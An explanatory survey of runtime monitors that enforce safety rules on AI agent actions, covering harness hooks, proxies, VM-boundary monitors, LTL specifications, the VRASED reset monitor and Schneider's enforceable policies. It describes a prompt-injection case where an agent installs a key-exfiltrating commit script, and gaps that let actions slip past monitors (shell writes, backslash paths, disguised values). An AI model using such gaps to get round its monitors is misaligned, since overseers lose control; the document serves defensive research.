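# Enforcing safety rules on AI agent actions at runtime: monitors that reset on violation and shields built from LTL specifications

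## What can a monitor outside an AI agent see and do?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output, for example by running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and the model can choose the wrong one by mistake or because its input contained an attacker's instructions (prompt injection). Developers can train the model to behave better, and they can also put a separate program, called a monitor, between the model and the software that carries out its actions. The monitor checks each action against a written rule while the agent runs and can intervene when an action would break the rule.

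Engineers built monitors of this kind long before language models, and two of their designs might work for AI agents. One is a hardware monitor, a small verified circuit that resets a processor when it detects a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the other, a shield computed in advance from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment.

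A company might let an AI office assistant read files and send messages, but forbid it to send anything outside the company once it has read a secret file. A monitor can easily check this rule, but it has to keep track of earlier actions, because the same email to a supplier is allowed before the assistant reads a secret file and forbidden afterward.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness, a program around the model, assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.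 The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The model only produces text. Nothing happens to a file or mailbox until the harness acts on the model's request, so a monitor can intervene between the request and its execution. Memory usually works the same way, with the agent saving notes to a file that a later step or session reads back into the prompt. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used agents' memory files to persist.

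None of this requires access to the model's internals. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning carries its decisions but affects the outside world only through tool calls. The Codex harness already works without full access to the model's reasoning. It receives a short readable summary and an encrypted block, which it sends back to OpenAI's server with the next query. A monitor in the harness can decide whether to allow a command without knowing why the model wants to run it, but it can't tell an honest mistake from sabotage. It also can't read everything the agent carries forward, because when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a compacted version that includes another encrypted item.

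### Where the monitor sits

The most convenient place for a monitor is the harness. Anthropic's agent development kit offers hooks, functions that a developer registers to run before or after a tool call. A hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier, and returns a decision. The documentation gives an example hook on the Write and Edit tools that protects a project's .env file, but it can miss writes to that file. If the model uses a shell command to write the file, the hook never runs. Even for Write and Edit, the hook tests whether the path ends in "/.env", so a Windows path with backslashes gets through.

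A monitor can also be a proxy between the model's client and the server that provides the tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one, ARM, for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside functions. ARM evaluates every tool message before it reaches the tool.

In both positions, if the agent writes a script and runs it, the monitor observes only the call "run this script", not what the script does. Hempel and colleagues therefore move the monitor to the boundary of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. There, tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as file and network events, each with a channel, a direction, an operation, a target and some content. The check adds about two milliseconds or less per operation. The system in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each proposed command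 in a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls, holds network requests at a proxy, and lets the results take effect only if the policy permits everything it observed.

A monitor placed further from the agent catches more actions but has less information about what they mean. A refund over the approved limit appears as a number in a named argument at the tool interface, but as one web request among many at the boundary of the virtual machine. Tether only approximates data flows, so it treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as copying the first into the second, even if the contents are unrelated. Kairos cannot track a value that the agent deliberately disguises. Hempel and colleagues do not cover harm caused by the agent's reply text alone.

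### What it can do about a violation

A monitor's bluntest response is to halt the run. It can instead block a single action, tell the agent that the action was blocked, and let the run continue. It can also replace the action with a different one. For example, one of Anthropic's sample hooks changes the path of every file the agent writes so that the file is saved in a sandbox directory.

A monitor can also delay an action, which is useful because an attack may look like ordinary work at first. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent setting up a code repository follows an outside guide and installs a script that will run at every commit, as many legitimate guides instruct. Kairos holds back the write and lets the agent continue on a staged copy of its files. When the agent commits, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the transmission,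 and a separate decision-maker, by default another language model, then discards the script. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, agents under Kairos completed 85.1% of benign tasks. Under a strict version that blocked everything the policy could not clear, they completed 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

The remaining response is a reset, which forces the monitored system back to a fixed starting state. This discards the state of the whole run, whereas Tether undoes only one proposed command when it throws away a staged copy. A reset is the hardware monitor's only response.

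### Requirements on a reference monitor

A monitor's verdicts are worth little if the agent can get around it or rewrite it. The standard account of what this demands comes from a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them could write programs and might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements:

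- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- Every reference must invoke it. This condition now goes by the name of complete mediation. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), has "small enough to be tested (exhaustively if necessary)".

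Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system's supervisor was working on the user's behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The supervisor could itself be considered the monitor, but it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

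Agent monitors have the same problem. *Causality Laundering* claims all three properties for ARM: it is the only path to the tools, it runs in a separate process from the model, and its four policy layers are deterministic and separately testable. Hempel and colleagues object to such claims in general. They argue that when a monitor covers only a declared interface, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment, not a property of the mechanism. This seems right, and Codex is an example. According to Bolin, its sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. How a monitor handles failure also matters. By default, when a guard hook in Anthropic's kit crashes, the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks, though a timeout blocks it.

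The requirement that the monitor be small may be the hardest of the three to meet. The components that Sistla and colleagues have to trust include the host's operating-system kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and the compiler for their policy language. That is far more code than Anderson had in mind, even if the policy is short and comes with proofs. A language model acting as judge cannot be analyzed completely, so Hempel and colleagues keep their model out of the trusted core and use it only to decide the cases that the policy defers.

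### Traces, safety and liveness

The trace, σ = e₁e₂…eₙ, is the sequence of events that the monitor has observed. The designer decides what counts as one step. Xiao and colleagues give each agent action one position in the trace and include the tool's result in the record of the call, so that "next" means the next action.

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step, such as "every message goes to a company address". A monitor can check an invariant without any memory of earlier steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and contrast it with a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. To apply the valve rule, a monitor has to record when the valve opened.

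Both are safety properties. Lamport explains in *Session 9 Liveness* that if an execution breaks a safety property, a finite portion of the execution is enough to tell. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a portion a bad prefix, meaning a finite sequence that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For example, if the rule is that every message received was previously sent, a trace in which an unsent message arrives is a bad prefix.

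A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, for instance that every customer who asks for a refund gets an answer. No finite trace refutes it, because the answer may still come. The exact definitions are due to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences. Then:

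- P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has some finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take "the assistant only reads until the manager approves, and the manager does approve." A monitor can enforce the safety part, which bans the assistant from doing anything but reading before approval, but not the liveness part, which requires the manager to approve eventually.

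Real sessions end, so a monitor can detect that a rule like the one about refunds was broken, but only once no action is left to block. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues treats the obligation as open while the session runs and as failed if the session ends without an answer.

### The secret-file rule as a formula and a machine

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules as formulas. Each formula contains atomic propositions, such as read_secret, that are either true or false at each step. Formulas can also use the usual logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and four operators that refer to time.

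| Formula | In words | Holds at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at step i+1 | X write_log |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at step i and every later step | G ¬delete_file |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at step i or some later step | F reply |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at step i or later, and φ at every step before that | read_only U approved |

The assistant's rule becomes G(read_secret → G ¬send_external), which means that if a step reads a secret file, neither that step nor any later one sends anything outside. The inner G includes the current step, so a single command that reads the file and uploads it also violates the rule. Kupferman and Vardi note that a formula is a safety formula if it negates only atomic propositions and uses no temporal operators other than G and X. The rule meets both conditions when rewritten without the arrow as G(¬read_secret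 ∨ G ¬send_external).

A finite-state machine with three states can therefore detect violations. It starts in *clean* and stays there if the assistant sends an external message. Reading a secret file moves it to *exposed*, where the assistant may read more files and write to colleagues without changing the state. An external message sent in *exposed* moves the machine to *violation*, and so does a single command in *clean* that reads a secret and sends it out. The machine never leaves *violation*, and the traces that end there are exactly the bad prefixes.

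Suppose the assistant confirms a meeting with a supplier, reads the salary file and emails a summary to the head of personnel. The machine goes from *clean* to *clean* to *exposed* to *exposed*, and the trace is permitted. If the assistant instead reads the salary file, emails the summary and then confirms the meeting, the machine goes to *exposed*, stays there, and reaches *violation* at the third step, even though the same confirmation was harmless when sent first.

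The rule is crude, since the confirmation may contain nothing from the salary file. Tether can be more selective because it labels files as well as recording events. In Sistla and colleagues' running example, an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and repeats the same upload command. The policy allows the first upload and denies the second, but still allows uploads of unrelated public files. The advantage of the crude rule is that it doesn't depend on tracing what became of the secret, so an agent can't get around it by paraphrasing or encoding the secret.

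The machine also enforces rules over longer spans than most existing monitors. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Under the secret-file rule, reading a secret file once restricts every later step of the run. However, the machine cannot determine on its own whether its propositions are true. Someone has to list the secret files and decide which addresses count as external, and these tests can fail even when the logic that uses them is sound, as happened with the .env hook that missed a backslash.

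A monitor's options also depend on when it observes an action. Xiao and colleagues compile formulas into machines like this one and consult them before each call runs. A monitor in this position, called a gate, can determine that the supplier email would lead to *violation*, block it, and remain in *exposed* while the assistant continues with internal work. If the monitor observes the email only after it has been sent, it can no longer block, replace or delay it, and can only halt or reset the assistant.

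## How does a hardware monitor that resets the processor work?

VRASED is a security design for very cheap microcontrollers, the single-chip computers in sensors, utility meters and household gadgets. Its monitor can respond to a forbidden memory access only by resetting the chip, because it cannot block individual accesses. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) prove that resetting the chip is enough to keep a secret key from malware that controls all the ordinary software on the device, provided that a short list of assumptions holds.

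### Remote attestation

The device needs the key for remote attestation, a way to check over a network whether malware has changed a device's software. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the device a random number called the challenge. The device computes a short code from the challenge, the contents of its memory and the secret key it shares with the verifier, and sends the code back. The verifier checks whether the code matches a memory state it considers valid. VRASED computed the code with HMAC, a standard method based on a hash function.

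If malware could read the key, it could compute the correct answer for a clean memory even when the memory is infected. A more expensive device would keep the key in a separate security chip. VRASED is meant for chips like the Texas Instruments MSP430, which has about 64 KB of addressable memory and may run without an operating system. Read-only memory holds both the key and the attestation program, so malware can't alter either. But the processor lets any program read that memory, so the monitor is needed to keep malware from reading the key.

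A valid attestation report shows what the memory contained, but not whether the software in it ever ran. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) added more hardware to VRASED to prove that the software ran.

### Seven signals in, one bit out

The monitor is a small circuit next to the processor core. It reads seven signals:

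| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PC | Program counter: the address of the instruction that the processor is executing |
| irq | Whether an interrupt is occurring, an event that makes the processor suspend its program and run another piece of code |
| D_addr | The memory address that the processor is accessing |
| R_en | Whether the processor is reading from memory |
| W_en | Whether the processor is writing to memory |
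| DMA_addr | The memory address that the DMA controller is accessing |
| DMA_en | Whether the DMA controller is active |

A direct memory access (DMA) controller is a separate component that copies data to and from memory while the processor does something else.

The monitor's only output is one bit, called reset. When the bit is 1, the processor core resets before it executes the next instruction.

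The seven signals tell the monitor only which address an instruction comes from and which address it accesses, not the value it reads or writes. The addresses are enough to identify the attestation program, because it sits at fixed addresses in read-only memory and no other code can occupy them.

### The rule that protects the key

The most important rule is

G(¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset)

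CR is the range of addresses that holds the attestation program, and KR is the range that holds the key. ∈ means "lies in" and ∧ means "and". PC ∈ CR is true when the processor is executing an instruction of the attestation program, and ¬(PC ∈ CR) is true when it is executing anything else. R_en is true when the processor is reading memory, and D_addr ∈ KR is true when the address belongs to the key. Reset must be 1 at any step where ¬(PC ∈ CR), R_en and D_addr ∈ KR are all true.

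A machine with two states, *Run* and *Reset*, enforces the rule. It stays in *Run* unless all three conditions hold at once. When malware executes an instruction that loads part of the key, they all hold because PC points to the malware, R_en is 1 and D_addr lies in KR. The machine then moves to *Reset* and its output becomes 1. The same load by the attestation program leaves the machine in *Run*.

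The rule is an invariant, so the machine needs no memory of earlier steps to check it. It has a second state only because the reset signal has to stay on until the chip has finished resetting. The output depends directly on the current inputs, so it changes in the same step as the violation.

### The other routes to the key

The attestation program is allowed to read the key, which makes it a tempting thing to misuse. An attacker might jump into the middle of it and run only a useful fragment, or interrupt it halfway and inspect what it left in the registers. Malware might also try to move itself to another part of memory during the measurement to avoid detection. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote eight more rules against such attempts, which appear here with their original numbers (the key rule is number 2):

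| No. | Formula | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | G(¬reset ∧ (PC ∈ CR) ∧ ¬(X PC ∈ CR) → (PC = CR_max ∨ X reset)) | Leaving the attestation program before its last instruction |
| 4 | G(¬reset ∧ ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (X PC ∈ CR) → (X PC = CR_min ∨ X reset)) | Entering it anywhere but at its first instruction |
| 5 | G(irq ∧ (PC ∈ CR) → reset) | Interrupting it |
| 6 | G(¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (R_en ∨ W_en) ∧ (D_addr ∈ XS) → reset) | Use of its private memory, XS, by other code |
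| 7 | G((PC ∈ CR) ∧ W_en ∧ ¬(D_addr ∈ XS) ∧ ¬(D_addr ∈ MR) → reset) | Writes by the attestation program outside XS and its result area, MR |
| 8 | G(DMA_en ∧ (DMA_addr ∈ KR) → reset) | DMA access to the key |
| 9 | G(DMA_en ∧ (DMA_addr ∈ XS) → reset) | DMA access to the private memory |
| 10 | G((PC ∈ CR) ∧ DMA_en → reset) | Any DMA activity while the attestation program runs |

In rules 3 and 4, X PC is the value of the program counter at the next step, and CR_min and CR_max are the addresses of the attestation program's first and last instructions. Under rule 3, if the processor leaves the program from any instruction other than the last, the monitor resets the chip at the next step.

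To apply these two rules, the monitor has to keep track of where the processor was a moment ago. It uses a state machine with five states: outside the program, at its first instruction, in the middle, at its last instruction, and *Reset*. A normal run passes through the first four in order and then returns to the outside state. Any other sequence, or an interrupt during the program, leads to *Reset*.

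The interrupt rule addresses a flaw in SMART, an earlier attestation design that relied on an instruction to disable interrupts immediately. During their verification work, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues discovered that the instruction takes effect after a delay, which put the key at risk. VRASED does not depend on this instruction, because the chip resets if any interrupt arrives during attestation.

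Rules 6 and 7 deal with the data that the attestation program leaves in memory. Its HMAC code comes from HACL*, a library of formally verified cryptography. To save time, this code does not erase its working memory when it finishes, so it leaves behind data that includes values derived from the key. VRASED reserves about 2.3 KB of memory for the attestation program alone, and the program may otherwise write only to the small area for its result.

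Complete mediation requires the DMA rules. A DMA controller accesses memory over its own wires, so its accesses don't appear on the processor's address signal. A monitor that read only the processor's signals would miss a DMA copy of the key.

Each of four small machines enforces a share of these rules. A logical OR combines their outputs, so the chip resets if any of the four signals a reset. Combining the machines cannot break a rule that held for one machine alone, because each rule in the table requires a reset in some situation and adding a machine can only add resets. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues still checked all the rules again on the combined circuit.

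### What the model checker proves

The check is automatic. The monitor is written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and Verilog2SMV translates it into the input format of the model checker NuSMV. NuSMV treats the circuit as a set of states with transitions between them and tests a formula against every state the circuit can reach. If the formula for the rule about the key passes, no sequence of input signals can indicate a read of the key by other code and leave reset at 0.

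This is weaker than a proof that no other code ever tries to read the key. The rule still holds if malware tries repeatedly and the chip resets each time. VRASED's machines enter *Reset* only on a violation, but the formulas don't require this, so even a circuit that keeps the reset bit at 1 forever would satisfy them. The NuSMV result therefore doesn't establish transparency, the requirement that a monitor leave rule-abiding behaviour unchanged.

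In a second proof, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a theorem-proving tool for LTL to show that the rules, a model of the chip's memory and the correctness of the HMAC code together imply that attestation is sound. Soundness here means that if the program runs from its first to its last instruction without a reset, its result is the correct HMAC of the memory as it stood at the start. Rule 3 keeps the processor from leaving the program early, rule 5 excludes interrupts, and rules 7 and 10 prevent the program and the DMA controller from changing the memory during the measurement. The proof does not cover runs that end in a reset, but these never finish and so produce no report that could mislead the verifier.

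They also proved that no efficient attacker can produce a valid report for memory contents that the device doesn't have, except with negligible probability. The proof depends on the key staying secret, which follows from rules 2 and 6 to 10, and on HMAC being unforgeable, which cryptographers generally assume.

### Why the reset comes in time

Malware can start a forbidden read, and the read may load part of the key into a register. The malware then needs another instruction to copy the register to memory or send its contents out of the device. The chip resets before that instruction runs, and the reset sets all registers to zero before any software resumes.

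The reset routine can take several clock cycles, however. If the monitor released the signal too early, a register might still hold part of the key when software started again. The last rule prevents this:

(11) G(reset → ((reset U PC = 0) ∨ G reset))

Once the signal is on, it stays on until the program counter is zero. The program counter is one of the registers that a reset clears, so a value of zero shows that the routine is complete. The second option, G reset, covers a chip that never finishes resetting, and including it makes the rule a safety property. Otherwise the rule would require the program counter to reach zero eventually, which is a liveness requirement that the monitor cannot fulfil. The rule still holds after the logical OR, because the machine that raised the signal keeps its own output at 1 until the program counter is zero.

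A reset does not clear the main memory. If an interrupt stops the attestation program halfway, values derived from the key remain in the private memory after the restart, and they are safe only because rule 6 resets the chip whenever other code accesses them. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues considered removing the private memory and having the program or the compiler erase these values instead. Each such variant needs a chip that wipes its whole memory at every start, since a reset can happen before the program has erased them. One variant runs HMAC a second time with a dummy key to overwrite the values left by the first run, which doubles the time to attest 4 KB from 450 to 900 milliseconds.

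According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, the attacker also gains nothing by being able to cause resets, because malware can always reset an unmodified chip by triggering a software fault.

The argument depends on four conditions that another system might not meet:

- The reset takes effect before the attacker can use what the violation gained.
- Whatever the reset doesn't clear stays behind a rule that remains in force afterward.
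- The attacker cannot alter the reset routine, which on this chip is part of the hardware.
- The violation has no lasting effect that a reset would have to undo.

VRASED meets the last condition because it protects a secret, which hasn't leaked if it never leaves the chip. A reset can't undo a motor's movement or unsend an agent's email. It also doesn't restore flash memory, which matters for an optional version of VRASED. In that version, the device authenticates the verifier's requests so that an attacker can't keep it busy with fake ones, and it stores a counter in flash memory to recognise old requests. Two extra rules reset the chip when other code or the DMA controller accesses the counter improperly. The counter is safe only if the reset prevents an improper write from taking effect, and the formulas don't establish this because they only require that an attempt triggers a reset.

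### What it costs

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VRASED into OpenMSP430, an open version of the MSP430 processor, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. An FPGA computes logic functions in small blocks called look-up tables and stores state in registers.

| | Original processor | With VRASED | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 1,842 | 1,964 | 122 (6.6%) |
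| Registers | 684 | 721 | 37 (5.4%) |
| Logic cells in total | 3,044 | 3,237 | 193 (6.3%) |
| Read-only memory for attestation | 0 | 4,500 bytes | |
| Private working memory | 0 | 2,332 bytes | |

The paper's text gives 19 extra registers, but its table and percentage both give 37. Sancus, a security design for the same processor, does attestation entirely in hardware and adds about 12 times as many look-up tables and 22 times as many registers as VRASED.

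On a desktop computer, NuSMV checked the combined circuit against all ten rules in 0.28 seconds with 13.6 MB of memory. The monitor meets Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to test exhaustively, since its state machines have a handful of states each and NuSMV examines only the monitor, not the processor.

### What the proof takes for granted

Because the processor is outside the proof, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues have to assume that it behaves as its specification says. They state this in five axioms about the hardware, and they add two about the compiler:

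- **A1:** The program counter always contains the address of the instruction that the processor is executing.
- **A2:** Whenever the processor reads or writes memory, D_addr contains the address and R_en or W_en is on.
- **A3:** Whenever the DMA controller accesses memory, DMA_addr contains the address and DMA_en is on.
- **A4:** At the end of a reset, all registers are zero, and no software can modify the reset routine.
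- **A5:** Whenever an interrupt happens, irq is on.
- **A6:** When a function returns, no register still holds a value that the function left there.
- **A7:** The compiled HMAC code does the same as the verified source code.

Most of the hardware axioms say that the signals accurately report what the processor is doing. If a memory access could happen without the right signal, the monitor would miss it even if its logic were correct. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that OpenMSP430 satisfies A1 to A5. They have to rely on the compiler's specification, since nobody had built a verified compiler for chips of this class. They also exclude physical attacks on the chip, and they translated the HMAC code's guarantee into LTL by hand.

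### Proof and device

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined Sancus and VRASED and found numerous weaknesses in the implementations that contradicted properties proved for the models. They argue that a proof is evidence about a mathematical model and never about a physical system.

The objection is right, but the proof is still useful. The device can leak even if NuSMV's result about the monitor circuit is correct, because no tool has verified the processor core, the compiled code or the connections between the parts. Engineers can at least use the explicit axioms to decide what to test. Translating the Verilog automatically also removes a common source of error, mistakes in a handwritten model of the monitor.

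Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, made testing systematic with a tool that derives a model of Sancus from the behaviour of the real design. Sancus lets a program run in a protected region of memory, isolated from the rest of the chip. The tool runs many combinations of attacker code and protected code on an exact simulation of the chip, records what an attacker could observe, and constructs a finite-state machine that reproduces these observations. It builds one machine for each of two values of a secret. If the attacker can tell the two machines apart, the secret leaks. To exclude leaks that are the programmer's own fault, the tool counts only those that an attacker who cannot interrupt the protected code would miss.

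Busi and colleagues used the tool to check the versions of Sancus in order. Six of the seven problems they took from the earlier study were present in the original version, and each disappeared with its fix and did not return. They couldn't test the seventh because the tool did not yet support the feature it involves. These results are statistical. With the settings they chose, each learned machine has at least a 99% chance of being wrong on no more than 1% of the action sequences, weighted by how often the tool's sampling produces them. All of this applies only to the kinds of attacker and program that they specified.

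The latest version of Sancus, with all the fixes in place, still differed from its formal model in two ways, both involving resets. In the model, a violation inside protected code raises an exception for software to handle, while the actual chip resets. An attacker can notice when a reset happens, so if its timing depends on a secret, the reset reveals information about that secret. According to Busi and colleagues, handling violations as the model does would not have prevented the leak either. In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues later worked on resolving the side channels that remained in the supposedly secure interrupt mechanism.

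This qualifies the claim that forced resets give an attacker nothing. The claim is plausible when malware causes the reset, since the attacker already knows what the malware did, but less so when trusted code causes it while handling a secret. VRASED is less exposed to this leak than Sancus because its HACL* code takes the same path whatever the key is, whereas Sancus runs any protected program a developer writes. Still, a designer who adds a reset should include it in the model of what an attacker can observe.

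### The price of stopping everything

A reset also stops harmless programs. In VRASED, an application that doesn't first disable interrupts when it calls the attestation program may lose its work if an interrupt triggers a reset. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues provide a wrapper function that disables interrupts, switches to the private memory, runs the attestation and restores everything afterward. The wrapper needs no verification, because an error in it can cause a reset but can't expose the key.

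Malware is a bigger problem for availability than carelessness, because a reset clears the registers but not the program memory, so the chip can restart with the same malware and violate the same rule again. Some newer designs also protect the program memory. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes a monitor that does this, though it still resets the whole chip when anything other than its own trusted software tries to modify the protected program. The paper uses Verilog2SMV and NuSMV in the same way as VRASED.

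A reset may be unacceptable for a device that has to act on time. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a syringe pump that a physician controls over a network. One task on its chip drives the motor, others measure the patient's temperature and run the display, and another handles communication. If an attacker exploits a bug in the communication task, a reset also interrupts the medication. Skipping the reset would keep the motor running but let the hijacked task continue.

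The PAIR design stops only the offending task. It keeps one bit per task to record whether that task may run, and it identifies the running task by comparing the program counter with each task's address range. A separate integrity monitor detects violations. In the prototype, this monitor checks, among other things, that every function returns to the place that called it, which a hijacked program typically fails to do. When the monitor reports a violation, PAIR clears the task's bit and raises an interrupt that software cannot disable. The interrupt makes the operating system kill the task and switch to another one. If any software, including the operating system, tries to start the task again, PAIR raises the interrupt again. Only a trusted software update restores the bits.

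Caulfield and colleagues verified two properties with NuSMV. In simplified notation:

- **Availability after a violation:** G(violation → X trigger), where trigger is the interrupt signal, and if task i is running when trigger is on, task i is off the list at the next step.
- **Integrity after a violation:** G(task i is running → (task i is on the list ∨ X trigger)).

As in VRASED, the formulas allow an attempted violation but guarantee a response to it. As described in words, the integrity property is that a removed task never runs before an update, but the formula lets such a task start and requires the interrupt at the next step.

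The check took 44 seconds and 1.38 GB of memory, far more than VRASED's but still easily affordable. PAIR adds 2.3% in memory and hardware and doesn't slow the tasks while they run normally. The kill itself takes about 136 microseconds, which could in principle delay the remaining tasks. Caulfield and colleagues derived when it does. Suppose that the attacked task would have run n times, for up to C microseconds each, while a less urgent task was waiting, and that it had used b microseconds before PAIR killed it. If the other urgent tasks run as often as before, the waiting task finishes no later than it otherwise would as long as

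n·C − b ≥ 136

Killing the attacked task therefore delays the waiting task only if the attacked task was nearly done. In a simulation of the syringe pump, the integrity monitor detected an attack on the communication task after 10.7 milliseconds. The motor task still delivered the full dose, and finished at 23.5 milliseconds instead of 24.6 because one fewer task was competing with it.

PAIR gives up some of the security of a reset. An interrupt does not return the chip to a known state, so any shared data that the hijacked task changed before its removal can still affect the other tasks. A killed task may also hold a lock that another task is waiting for, in which case both stop. Caulfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. PAIR also depends completely on the integrity monitor, which they did not verify. If the monitor misses a violation, PAIR does not respond,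 and if it raises a false alarm, PAIR removes a healthy task. PAIR helps the patient only if the attack hits a task that the pump can do without. If it hits the motor task, PAIR stops the medication until someone delivers a trusted update, whereas an ordinary reset would at least restart the pump, though with the same vulnerability.

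## Which rules can a monitor enforce by stopping a program?

VRASED resets the whole chip and PAIR kills a single task, but both watch what a program does and stop it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such mechanisms can enforce. His monitor observes a program, the target, and terminates it when its next step would break the rule. The monitor doesn't analyse the target's code, predict its later steps or work out what it would have done with other input. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor fit this description.

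### The security automaton

Schneider models such a monitor as a security automaton with four parts:

- a countable set Q of states
- a set Q₀ of initial states, taken from Q
- a countable set I of input symbols, which stand for the steps that the target can take
- a transition function δ, which gives, for each state q and symbol s, the set δ(q, s) of states that the automaton may enter next

A countable set of states can be infinite, as long as the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The automaton can be in several states at once, so it keeps a set of current states, which starts as Q₀. When the target is about to take step s, the automaton collects the states in δ(q, s) for every current state q. If there are any, they become the current states and the target takes the step. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target.

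Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". A read moves it from the first to the second, and it then stays there on any step other than a send. It has no transition for a send from that state, so the monitor terminates a program that tries one. The secret-file machine for the office assistant works the same way, except that it has an explicit *violation* state instead of a missing transition.

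### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider defines a policy very broadly, as a yes-or-no test P on the set of all runs that a target can produce. The monitor sees only one run, so it needs a test p that applies to single runs. He derives three conditions:

1. P holds for a set of runs exactly when p holds for every run in the set.
2. If p fails for a finite run τ, it also fails for every continuation of τ.
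3. If p fails for a run, it already fails for some finite beginning of that run.

The first condition holds because the monitor evaluates each run in isolation. The second is needed because the target might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable run continue even if a later step could repair it. The third requires a monitor that rejects a run to do so after finitely many steps.

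Conditions 2 and 3 together mean that every unacceptable run has a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property. But a monitor can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the program, because they depend on events it can't prevent, such as the passage of time.

Several of these monitors can run in tandem and enforce all their rules, because each can only remove runs, and removing runs never breaks a safety property. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the one its designer wants, but it will then stop some harmless runs.

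Schneider notes that the class of enforceable policies stays the same if a monitor, instead of terminating the target, may notify it and let it try another step. Agent monitors often work this way. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that look for security holes in a client's website. A contract lists the permitted hosts, the permitted kinds of request, a budget and the places where reports may go. In the paper's example, the agent may send up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, and one page redirects it to a host outside that domain. The monitor allows the request that returned the redirect but denies the request to the outside host.

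David and colleagues prove that every breach of a contract has a finite witness, and that the actions the monitor lets through satisfy the contract whatever the model does, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the core theorems. They do not address liveness rules.

### Rules that say "eventually"

The rule that a shop must eventually serve every customer who has paid is a liveness property. It has no bad prefixes, so the monitor never stops the program. Schneider gives an automaton for a weaker rule: after taking a customer's payment, the only action the shop may take is to serve that customer. The shop can still keep the money and stop working without breaking this rule.

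A deadline turns an "eventually" rule into a safety property. For example, an agent might have to answer each refund request within ten steps. A monitor can enforce this by halting the agent before an eleventh step if it hasn't answered. Halting keeps the agent from doing other things instead of answering, but it can't make the agent answer, so the customer still has no answer.

### Rules that compare several runs

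Information flow rules fail the first of Schneider's conditions. Such a rule might require that nobody can learn a secret value y from a public value x. Schneider points out that the set of all conceivable runs satisfies this rule, because x and y vary independently across those runs. A program that produces only the runs in which x equals y violates the rule, even though its runs are a subset of that set. If runs could be judged one at a time, removing some of them could not create a violation.

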